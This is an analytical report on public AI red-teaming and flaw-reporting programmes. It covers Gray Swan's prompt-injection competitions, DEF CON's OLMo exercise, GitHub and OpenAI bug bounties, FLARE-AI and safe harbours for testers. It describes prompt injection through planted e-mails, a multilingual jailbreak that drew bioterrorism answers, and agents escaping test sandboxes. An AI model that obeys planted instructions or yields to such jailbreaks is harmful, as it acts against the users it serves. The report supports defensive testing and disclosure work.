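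The pattern also affects who needs to see the results. Gray Swan published only 95 of the attacks, all of them against Qwen and none of which worked on any closed model (one whose developer keeps its inner workings private). It gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on open ones, and gave the British and American institutes everything. In the spring, the sponsoring developers had received the full set. The new restriction prevents a developer from reading attacks on a rival's product, but it also means that a developer with a weaker model doesn't automatically receive the attacks most likely to break it, those that beat a rival's sturdier model. That developer can ask Gray Swan to run the whole benchmark against its model, but a score is less useful for repairs than the attacks themselves.

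### What a competition score says about a product

Suppose the travel agency builds its assistant on a model that scored 0.5%. That score is an average over everything the participants tried, including first guesses and ideas that never worked on anything. A dishonest hotel would experiment until it found an attack that worked, and then send that one again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. The agency should therefore expect such an e-mail's chance of working to be much closer to one in two than to one in 200.

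The experimental conditions also made attacks easier. Participants saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas the hotel would have to guess how the agency had set up its assistant. Gray Swan asked developers who normally run filters in front of their models to switch the filters off, and most models ran without extended reasoning. The agency may also have protections that the score doesn't reflect, such as a booking system that prompts the customer to confirm every change.

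Other conditions made attacks harder. Participants had only one chance to influence the agent in each conversation, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted message, but that bound can hold only for attackers of about the same ability. On a copy of the arena, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

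The competition's scores are better evidence for comparing models than for predicting how often a product will fail. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers each, and every participant saw a different set of code names, which made it hard to concentrate on a famous model. The ranking also stayed fairly stable as the number of attempts grew. The results give buyers little reason to assume that the cleverest model is the safest. The competition found only a weak link between a model's results on hard science questions and its resistance to attack, and with 13 models, that link could easily be chance.

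The choice of scenarios can still change the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts when operating a computer and 8.9% when calling tools. Three models could not process images, so their results exclude the computer scenarios. Agents that worked on code failed least often, perhaps because Gray Swan built those scenarios from real transcripts but simulated parts of the others. If so, the more artificial scenarios may exaggerate how often a real agent would fail.

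The competition also had possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, and attacks on Anthropic's Claude models succeeded least often. This could suggest bias, although Claude models had also done best in the spring, and participants in both contests didn't know which model they were attacking. Several developers whose models were tested paid for prizes or helped with the paper. Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The two government institutes have the full data and could check the results.

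Scores also become outdated quickly. Google had the weakest model in the 2025 competition. In December 2026, however, two Google models did best on prompt injection in a new Gray Swan tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker and the competition count successes differently, so their percentages aren't comparable, but an agency that avoided Google because of the 2025 ranking would be relying on an outdated result. It would do better to use recent scores to shortlist models and then test its own assistant with all the protections in place.

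### The 2026 relaunch and the supply of testers

Gray Swan has repeated the competition on planted instructions several times since 2025. On 20 October 2026 it relaunched the Arena with a larger version called IPI Black, which offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Participants attacked production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Testing the harness should make the results more relevant to customers than testing the model alone, though a harness is only part of the product.

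Agents that can use real software also need closer supervision during a test. The new rules require a human participant to drive every agent. If Gray Swan catches anyone ignoring an agent that starts misbehaving, it bars them from that competition and later ones. The agents work in sealed-off simulated environments. Gray Swan and outside testers first try to break out of these environments themselves, and Gray Swan watches for signs that an agent has escaped. The 2025 rules had a different aim, banning automated tools so that participants would write every attack by hand.

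Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024, contestants mostly had to talk a chatbot into a forbidden answer, and clever ones could usually beat even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become harder to break, and an attack on an agent may involve setting up a test environment and planting text on a website. He said the Arena's community, measured by its Discord channel, has stayed at about 15,000 people, but only because Gray Swan works hard to keep them interested. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000. Neither figure shows how many are active or skilled.

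Turnout figures are available for three competitions and provide a little more evidence. The figures for the first come from Gray Swan.

| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person | Prizes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| September–October 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | about 160 | $40,000 |
| March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1,800,000 | about 900 | $171,800 |
| Late 2025 | 464 | 272,000 | about 590 | $40,000 |

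The first and last competitions offered the same prize money, but the last attracted about a quarter fewer people, and each made nearly four times as many attempts. That fits Fredrikson's account of a smaller, more committed group. But the tasks also changed from chatbots to agents, and the much larger turnout in spring 2025 suggests money and publicity matter at least as much as skill.

Fredrikson also has a commercial interest in the claim, since a shortage of good testers makes his network more valuable. But he told Kahn that an undergraduate without a technical background could become "pretty competent" without years of experience, and the new beginners' challenges rest on the same assumption.

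Keeping testers willing to take part may be the harder problem. If a model becomes twice as hard to break and the prize stays the same, a tester's expected pay per hour falls by half, and people with well-paid jobs will stop taking part. Forbes describes a 23-year-old security engineer who took part in more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or about $10 for each. He started for fun and carried on because he came to think the testing was important, but not everyone will continue for that reason.

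Participants may also care how their attacks are used. During a competition in spring 2025, Gray Swan told them that it did not train its own defences on their submissions. By May 2026, according to Forbes, it was using Arena data to train two commercial products, an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal. The earlier statement may have covered only that competition. Still, people who want to help make AI safer may be less willing to spend a weekend improving a product that Gray Swan sells, especially if they earn nothing for it.

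## The 2024 DEF CON exercise and the problem of judging AI flaws

In August 2024, attendees of the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas could earn cash by finding flaws in a language model. AI Village, a community group that runs AI events at the conference, did not select participants for skill or trust, so they were an open crowd like the competitors in Gray Swan's public Arena. But Gray Swan's competitors scored for each successful attack, while DEF CON participants had to write a report arguing that the model fell short of its documentation, and a panel then decided whether the argument was sound.

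The exercise, called Generative Red Team 2, tested OLMo, an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and WildGuard, Ai2's filter for harmful requests and answers. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write that 495 people took part over two days and prepared 200 reports. Participants won $7,400 of the $10,000 prize pool, an average of $37 a report. One security engineer won $2,350, almost a third of the money awarded.

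The panel of judges came from Ai2 and from UL Research Institutes, which worked with Ai2 on the model's safety. They acted as a company deciding whether to fix a reported flaw or warn users about it. Ai2 was grading reports on its own model, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their bounties. But participants who disagreed could appeal to independent experts, and AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal and model response after the event. The paper is frank, but members of the panel wrote it about their own work.

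### Measuring a flaw against the model's stated purpose

AI Village had no settled definition of an AI flaw, so it measured OLMo against its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the card's stated intent and scope. Ai2 wrote a new card for the event and deliberately included claims that the model could not meet, such as that it supported all common uses of a language model. According to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a participant who later described the event for CSET, another such claim was that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

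The judges graded each report on the three criteria in AI Village's *Rubric*. For significance, they asked whether the report showed a violation that warranted changing the card or the model. For consistency, they compared the result with the model's published evaluations. For evidence, they asked how many prompts the tester had collected, and how the tester had chosen and altered them. AI Village advised people to look for behaviour that the published evaluations didn't cover, because contradicting an existing result required stronger proof.

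With this method, people can agree that something is a flaw without first agreeing on what counts as harm. Suppose the travel agency's card states that its assistant changes a booking only after the customer confirms. A planted e-mail that triggers a change is a flaw, even if the change does the customer no harm. But if the card states only that the assistant "helps with travel", a tester has little to contradict. Ai2 wanted people to find gaps, but a company that pays for each one has a reason to promise less in its card.

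McGregor and colleagues discuss two ways of writing such a document. A developer can claim that a model is suitable for everything and rule out uses as they prove unsafe, which is roughly how most developers write model cards now. Or it can list the uses it has evidence are safe and treat everything else as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues expect the best solution to combine the two. A list of supported uses would be easy for the agency to write but hard for the developer of a general chatbot.

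The method also depends on the evaluations behind the card being accurate. The organisers had assumed they were, but AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* reports that faulty evaluations could give false assurances about the model. For the third exercise, in 2025, AI Village therefore planned to pay people for finding errors and omissions in the evaluations.

### Why one bad answer was not enough

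AI Village's first exercise, in 2023, was a contest to find single examples of bad behaviour. It drew 2,244 people, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, but AI Village later concluded that it had found no previously unknown flaws.

A single example is weak evidence because a 95% claim on a card already allows for some failures. *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, from AI Village, points out that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only 100 attempts on average to catch it misbehaving. Suppose a tester wants to show that OLMo refuses fewer than 95% of toxic questions about a particular group. If it answers two of 20 questions, it has refused only 90%, but a model with a true refusal rate of 95% would do at least that badly about 26% of the time. If it answers 20 of 200, the refusal rate is the same, but that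 chance falls to about 0.3%.

The tester also has to show that they haven't reported only the model's worst results. Someone who asks 20 questions about each of 50 groups has about a 55% chance of finding at least one group for which the model answers four or more questions, even if its true refusal rate is 95% for every group. A report on that group alone would look convincing. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, which made it hard for testers to hide their unsuccessful attempts.

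Many participants started with jailbreaks anyway, and after half a day the judges changed the payments. They raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report showing that the card needed to change, and added a $50 award for a single prompt that violated it. They then reviewed the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because people could have mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, the judges then limited the small award to other kinds of failure.

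The security engineer who won the most was frustrated twice, first when the judges rejected his single examples and again when they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. He kept talking to the judges and won two $500 awards, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments and the later change of rules. Few others got as far. If the total included his $1,000 bonus, the rest could cover at most 12 awards of $500, so the great majority of the 200 reports must have fallen short of the full standard.

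### One report from claim to verdict

Shea-Blymyer's first report was a jailbreak too. He got OLMo to answer a question about bioterrorism by switching between languages. The judges advised him to improve the report, and he earned a bounty after adding some statistics. The organisers then required reports in English, because the judges struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. This rule reduced the judges' work but also excluded failures that appear only in other languages.

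On the second day, he asked an organiser how a flaw differed from a vulnerability, and concluded that he should be attacking the model card instead of the model. The card didn't mention legal advice, and he remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble after using ChatGPT for research, so he set out to show that OLMo was unsafe for such work. At first he tried to get it to agree with common legal misconceptions. This worked well, but he had to read every answer closely to confirm it was wrong. He then asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", which was much easier to grade because any summary it produced had to be made up.

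Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts, with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges replied that he was close to the higher award but needed 20 different prompts. Running one prompt many times shows how reliably it causes a failure, but not how widely the problem extends. If all eight prompts had worked, he could have said with 95% confidence that at least 69% of similar prompts would work. With 20 out of 20, that figure rises to 86%. These calculations treat the prompts as a random sample, but he wrote his own and revised them as he went. Still, success with 20 invented legal documents would make it unlikely that the problem lay in the wording of one or two questions.

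Shea-Blymyer added 12 prompts and resubmitted the report. The judges accepted it, and the model card gained a warning that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and was no replacement for a qualified professional. He won the grand prize for best single submission because his report showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses.

The verdict changed only the model card, so the model could presumably still summarise the Nevada bill. McGregor and colleagues say the change makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat the mistake of the lawyers who filed invented cases in court. This seems optimistic, because a lawyer who reads model cards is probably careful already. They also acknowledge that other OLMo documentation, which the participants had not received, ruled out legal advice, so the winning report exposed a gap in the card more than a danger that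 Ai2 had overlooked.

### What overloaded the judges

Each report was a scientific argument, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging one to a small peer review. The panel began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It sent most back at the first stage, commonly because they gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that the failure was systematic. Even so, the judges worked nonstop all weekend to evaluate every report by hand, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024).

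The reporting tools added to the work. The organisers had only three months to plan the exercise, so they built the reporting system from four existing pieces of software. Testers could not mark each answer as safe or unsafe and had to explain their judgements in free text. The automatic scores confused people more than they helped. Spot checks also found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The judges solved many of these problems by acting as a help desk, which would be hard for a developer with testers in 40 countries to copy.

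Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as harmful. The same answer could be harmless or dangerous depending on the user, and illegal or celebrated depending on the country. The panel could consult legal experts, and its members looked up facts such as whether a chemical formula belonged to a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel coped partly because hackers with similar experience submitted similar reports.

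They suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This is reasonable for a travel assistant that customers ask about medication, but it would be drastic for a general-purpose chatbot, since no company has experts on everything people ask about.

While reading the reports, the judges also discovered that when WildGuard detected a harmful exchange in their system, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo didn't always follow that instruction. Many of the reports therefore reflected how Ai2's two programs worked together in the event's setup, which the participants didn't know about. Anthropic's first bounty had exposed a similar error, where an answer continued for a while after the classifier had flagged it. McGregor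 and colleagues recommend that developers document the performance of the whole system, because users depend on all of it.

For future exercises, the organisers recommend report templates, a way to label answers, better tools for automated testing, and a public list of successful reports so that newcomers can see what a good one looks like. They would keep a small reward for single examples, but limit it. The 2024 exercise had no screening, and they now recommend some, based on past reports instead of an application form. They suggest a reputation system like Bugcrowd's, which filters submissions by the tester's past success. In a commercial programme, they would also block people whose data contradicted their claims.

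### What open participation added in other exercises

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises from late 2024. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that recruits and trains people to evaluate AI, ran them with government partners. Several of the paper's authors work at the non-profit.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran an online contest as part of a pilot. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make an AI meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film guide reveal spoilers. A travel agency could learn a lot from a group like this, since people don't need hacking skills to spot an itinerary that allows only ten minutes to change airports.

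The organisers chose testers for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first. The testers worked in two teams at a security conference that October and attacked office software submitted by four model owners. The open contest had become a way to screen testers for a smaller group, as Gray Swan's Arena has. The third exercise, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for bias in the languages and cultures of nine countries, a kind of failure that DEF CON's English-only rule had excluded. It also produced data for new benchmarks.

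Kennedy and colleagues argue that public participants understand the norms of the places where people will use a system, while a developer's own staff may not. This is plausible, especially for the Singapore exercise, but the paper doesn't count the flaws participants found or compare them with a screened group's results. It is therefore stronger evidence that organisers can recruit a varied crowd than that such a crowd finds more flaws.

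### A standard report and protection for testers

The DEF CON judges could walk over to a tester and explain what was missing, but most people who find an AI flaw have nobody to ask. Several of the people behind the DEF CON paper have worked on ways to help them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises proposals by 34 authors for a standard flaw report, legal protection for testers, and a centre that would pass reports to everyone affected.

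The standard report would include the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the tester would also state how often relevant prompts produce bad answers. A developer could then compare reports from independent testers without asking each of them the same questions.

Collecting those figures can put testers at greater risk, because someone who sends 300 requests for forbidden material looks more like an attacker than someone who sends one. A safe harbour would help, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

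In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues them. The protection covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. If the travel agency adopted it, a tester could safely attack the agency's booking tools, but the company that supplies the underlying model might still close her account. The agency would need that company's agreement before the test.

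Existing disclosure terms can also conflict with the kind of evidence the DEF CON judges wanted. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy limits researchers to actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability may exist. That rule suits a database, where one record proves the flaw and copying a thousand more would harm people. But for a model that fails one time in 20, proof may take hundreds of attempts, and a cautious researcher won't want to guess whether Anthropic would consider them all necessary. A safe harbour for AI testing should therefore explicitly allow repeated trials, perhaps up to a stated number.

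### FLARE-AI and who has adopted it

A tester who finds a flaw that affects several developers currently has to report it to each of them. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms range from seven fields to 53, and finds that only three allow anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a responsible researcher might spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations. They released FLARE-AI, a free and open-source reporting system, on 1 July 2026.

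The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Other reporters see only the questions relevant to their case. They must fill in six fields and can complete up to 30. Developers had asked for details such as the model's version and whether the tester used it through a website, a developer interface or another company's product. They can't tell this from a report that only names "Claude".

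FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients. The reporter can download the file and send it herself, or choose who should receive it. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Suppose a tester finds that a planted e-mail works on the agency's assistant and on two other companies' models. With full routing in place, she could notify all three companies and a public incident database with one report.

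She might also send it to the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established group at Carnegie Mellon that helps software companies handle shared vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI connects to the center's reporting platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report and contact the affected developers if it warrants action. They can also look for other products with the same weakness, which is hard for one tester working in her spare time.

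FLARE-AI does not require figures on how often a flaw occurs. This makes sense for a parent who has seen a chatbot say something alarming to a child, because the developer should hear about it even if nobody has run 200 trials. But the DEF CON judges returned most of their reports for lack of systematic evidence, and easier routing could send one such report to ten triage teams at once. A good compromise might be to accept short reports and ask for repeated trials only if the first reader thinks the flaw is serious. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, which helped to clarify confusing terms and add missing options. Later research will have to determine whether FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or speeds up triage.

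Adoption has been limited so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not mean they agreed to receive reports. At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, which Zhu and colleagues did not name. HackerOne also named no adopters when it announced its safe harbour, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

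Anthropic has separately adopted some of these ideas in its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Testers may tell other affected developers immediately and may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks, so someone who finds a way to get biological weapons information from the same model is still bound by the stricter terms of the private bounty.

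*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that AI vendors tended to add AI risks to their disclosure policies only after researchers had published the problems or real incidents had occurred. Model developers were the most likely to mention AI flaws explicitly. Many companies that build products on those models had only a generic security policy, so a tester who found a problem in a travel agency's AI assistant might not know whether the agency would count it as a flaw.

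## GitHub's two-tier bounty and the flood of machine-written reports

GitHub, where more than 180 million developers store and share code, has a bug bounty that mostly covers ordinary software, but it also says which flaws in its AI products it will pay for. GitHub tightened the programme twice in 2026, after AI tools had made reports much quicker to write than to check.

### Which AI flaws GitHub pays for

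GitHub accepts reports on the web features of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and on Copilot's command-line version and a coding agent that takes on a task and proposes changes to a project. Features that aren't yet public are out of scope, and reports about flaws in the chat extension for the VS Code editor go to Microsoft, which maintains the extension.

GitHub pays for a prompt injection only if it has a concrete effect on security. Someone who hides a sentence in a project file and gets Copilot to answer in limericks earns nothing. The same trick may earn a bounty if it exposes data from another customer's repository (the store that holds a project's code), gives the attacker extra permissions, or makes Copilot act without required confirmation. The travel agency could adopt the same rule and pay only for injections with a concrete effect, such as a changed booking.

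The rule makes grading easier because triagers can more easily check whether data left a repository than whether an answer was harmful. It also excludes many reports, including those about insecure code that Copilot suggests, which GitHub accepts by email but doesn't pay for. In May 2026, GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* listed six kinds of Copilot report that earn no reward. By late November it listed twelve, and three of the new ones were about the coding agent. GitHub presumably added them because it was receiving too many such reports.

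GitHub argues that a user who asks an AI tool to analyse untrusted code has chosen to trust that code. This is hard to accept when a developer asks Copilot whether a stranger's project is safe, because she doesn't trust it yet. GitHub would still pay if text planted in the code got Copilot past a real security control, so the objection applies mainly to misleading answers.

### The queue and the rules of May 2026

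Every bad report takes up the time of GitHub's own staff. According to GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?*, a security engineer triages each submission, and at least two engineers must agree on the severity and the amount before GitHub pays. One person with a language model can produce dozens of plausible reports in an afternoon, and an engineer has to triage them all.

In May, GitHub described a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact, though it gave no figures. Some had no proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack). Others described theoretical attacks that did not withstand scrutiny, or repeated findings that GitHub had already excluded. GitHub now treats a report without a working proof of concept as incomplete. Researchers must also verify their tools' output and check the list of exclusions before they submit. HackerOne, which hosts the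 programme, gives researchers a score called Signal based on the results of their earlier reports, and a report on an excluded subject can lower it.

GitHub doesn't object to AI tools and uses them in its own security work, but it holds the human sender responsible for a report's accuracy. This policy seems wise, since a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce and would drive away good researchers. GitHub also asked for shorter reports, because AI-written padding makes the finding harder to spot. If a valid report leads to a fix but shows no significant risk, the sender now gets merchandise instead of money.

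Requiring a proof of concept makes the sender, who knows most about the claim, do some of the checking. This works less well for AI flaws that appear only occasionally.

### Lower public rates and a permanent VIP tier

The queue was still growing in July, when Cassell (2026), in *Next chapter*, announced a larger change. From 27 July, GitHub would pay fixed, much lower public rates, and would pay more to members of a permanent, invitation-only VIP programme. The old ranges in the table come from the policy GitHub published in January 2025.

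| Severity | Public rate before | Public rate from 27 July 2026 | VIP rate from 27 July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000+ | $10,000 | $30,000+ |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that the new public rates are half the bottom of the old ranges, or 59% below it for low-severity flaws. They are 67% to 88% below the top. VIP members earn three to four times the new public rate, but every VIP rate lies within the old public range. GitHub has largely kept its old prices for a smaller group and cut them for everyone else, although it can still add a bonus for exceptional work.

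Reports sent before 27 July kept the old rates. This was fair to people already waiting in the queue, but it also gave anyone with an unreported finding five days to submit it at those rates.

The VIP programme already existed, and GitHub (2023) described private tests in which its members examined unreleased features. Until the change, an invitation required at least $20,000 in earnings and two reports in two years. GitHub now requires one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. The last threshold is fairly low, since seven low-severity findings earn only $1,750 at the new public rates. The announcement doesn't set a period for reaching these totals or guarantee an invitation to everyone who reaches them.

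The gap between the tiers could also delay reports. Suppose a researcher finds a critical flaw when she expects to be invited to the VIP tier soon. She can take $10,000 now or wait for a chance at $30,000. On those figures alone, waiting has the higher expected payout if she has more than a one-in-three chance of getting the invitation before anyone else reports the flaw. GitHub's users remain exposed while she waits. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying the VIP rate for any finding that earns someone an invitation.

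Researchers whose Signal is below a threshold that GitHub hasn't disclosed may send only a few reports while they build a record. HackerOne gives them up to four at first. Its general limit for new researchers is four trial reports per programme in any 30 days, so someone whose first attempts fail may be able to try again later. If each report has a 15% chance of being valid, a newcomer has about a 48% chance of at least one valid report in four. As The Hacker News points out, newcomers also have to learn GitHub's security model, and GitHub may initially underrate a good finding.

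### What a valid finding costs to check

A company might accept these disadvantages because vetting can reduce the time it spends checking reports. In an example with invented numbers, an open bounty receives 200 reports, of which ten are valid, and each takes an hour to check. The company therefore spends 20 hours checking for each valid report. If a vetted group sends 20 reports, of which ten are also valid, the company spends two hours for each valid report.

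By that measure the vetted group is ten times as efficient, but closing the open bounty may still be a mistake. Suppose the vetted group would have found eight of the open bounty's ten flaws anyway, and only newcomers would have found the other two. Closing the bounty would then save 200 hours of work but miss two flaws, which is 100 hours per missed flaw. At $100 per engineer hour, that is $10,000 per flaw before any bounty payments. That is very little to pay to find a flaw that lets strangers read private code, but far too much for an error page that reveals a little technical detail.

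The company can't know in advance which kind it will lose. In Gray Swan's competition on planted instructions, one person wrote every attack in the most widely useful family, which suggests that rare contributors can matter a great deal. The Hacker News raises the same concern about GitHub, which now works most closely with people who have already succeeded in its programme.

A company can reduce triage time without excluding anyone. If 150 of the 200 reports lack a proof of concept and a triager can reject each of those in six minutes, the total falls from 200 hours to 65, or 6.5 hours per valid finding. GitHub's May rules could have a similar effect. A cap on newcomers' reports goes further by limiting how many one person with a language model can send, but it does little if a thousand people each send four.

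The example also assumes that good and bad reports take equally long to check. A fluent false report can take longer than a true one, because the triager has to work out why the attack doesn't succeed.

### How reports to curl changed

The clearest case of a programme closing under this load is that of curl, a free data-transfer tool that billions of devices use. GitHub says other programmes have also shut down but doesn't name them. Low-quality reports were already a problem for curl in 2024, when Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) that 65.3% of reports were "not even a bug". He was one of seven people on its security team.

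By January 2026, less than 5% of the reports sent to curl described real vulnerabilities. Seven reports arrived within 16 hours that month. Some described genuine bugs, which took a good while to deal with, but none described a vulnerability. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of the month. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), Stenberg mainly wanted to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

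Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (12 February 2026) notes that fewer reports came in at first. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so he couldn't tell which change was responsible. Reporting through GitHub worked badly, and Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without payment.

The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) found that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, although nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. They also arrived about twice as fast as in 2025. In the week before his newsletter of 11 April, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Many of that spring's reports that didn't describe real vulnerabilities described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

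Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing for money. But better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement, because the number of reports rose even though curl no longer paid for them. In an online poll Stenberg ran, people from dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported a similar change. A poll of his followers is weak evidence, but it suggests that the cause wasn't specific to curl.

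If each report takes an hour, the improvement would cut the time spent per valid finding from more than 20 hours to about six and a half. It would not reduce the team's total work, because there are twice as many reports and more of them require a fix. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project. Vetting the senders would do little to reduce this workload, since somebody still has to fix the flaws they find.

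The overload can also hurt researchers. *Refactoring English* (2026) describes how one researcher, who finds flaws with AI, sent Meta eight reports, including one about a flaw that he said let an attacker run code remotely. He heard nothing for several weeks. He then contacted the product's developers, who got his reports past triage, but two weeks later nothing more had happened. Another company replied within a day and then went silent for more than a month. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the faster responses GitHub promises its VIP members may be worth nearly as much to them as the money.

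### OpenAI's higher rewards

OpenAI, by contrast, raised the rewards in its security bounty in November 2026. The programme covers conventional security flaws in its products, so it is separate from the biology bounties and from the public programme for misuse and safety risks that OpenAI (2026) opened in March.

Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. It now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the developer interface. The maximum for an exceptional one is still $100,000. The company also introduced five loyalty tiers, a bonus for good reports and temporary campaigns on new features. It applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and topped up rewards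 from the previous 30 days.

The bonuses multiply. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the factors as 1.15 for a high-quality report and 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature. At the highest loyalty tier, an exceptional flaw with both bonuses would earn $171,925, which implies a loyalty factor of 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports an example from OpenAI in which the reward for a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, made up of a $30,000 base reward and all three bonuses. A researcher with no loyalty bonus would get $44,850 for the same report. Top-tier loyalty thus adds about 15% at OpenAI, whereas VIP status at GitHub triples the reward for a critical flaw. OpenAI also bases its quality bonus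 on the report itself, so a newcomer can earn it the first time.

OpenAI's rewards were fairly low by industry standards before it raised them. Punto Informatico mentions a security firm that received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. Clubic notes that OpenAI didn't explicitly present the increase as a response to machine-written reports, so the increase isn't a direct test of GitHub's approach.

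Higher rewards could also make the flood worse. A guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $30,000 has an expected value of $30, which is good pay for a minute with a language model. A 15% bonus for quality won't discourage someone who loses nothing when a guess fails. OpenAI may cope better than curl's volunteers because its engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities. If those models can also reject bad reports with little effort, OpenAI can handle more of them.

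Neither company appears to have published figures on report quality since its change. GitHub's share of valid reports would probably rise even if the new rules had driven good newcomers away, so a more useful figure would be the number of serious flaws that people outside the VIP tier still report.

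## Whether outside researchers find what internal teams miss

GitHub and OpenAI pay outside researchers very differently, but both expect them to find flaws that employees would miss. For ordinary software, there is fairly good evidence that outsiders find different flaws from those employees find, although this evidence doesn't show that employees would never have found them. For AI systems, the evidence is much thinner, and most of it compares people with automated attackers.

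### The arithmetic of many searchers

The usual argument for having many testers uses the same arithmetic as repeated tries of a single attack. Suppose each tester has only a 5% chance of finding a flaw. If *n* testers search independently and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Two testers would find the flaw about 10% of the time, twenty about 64%, and a hundred more than 99%, so a company that kept adding testers would eventually find nearly every flaw.

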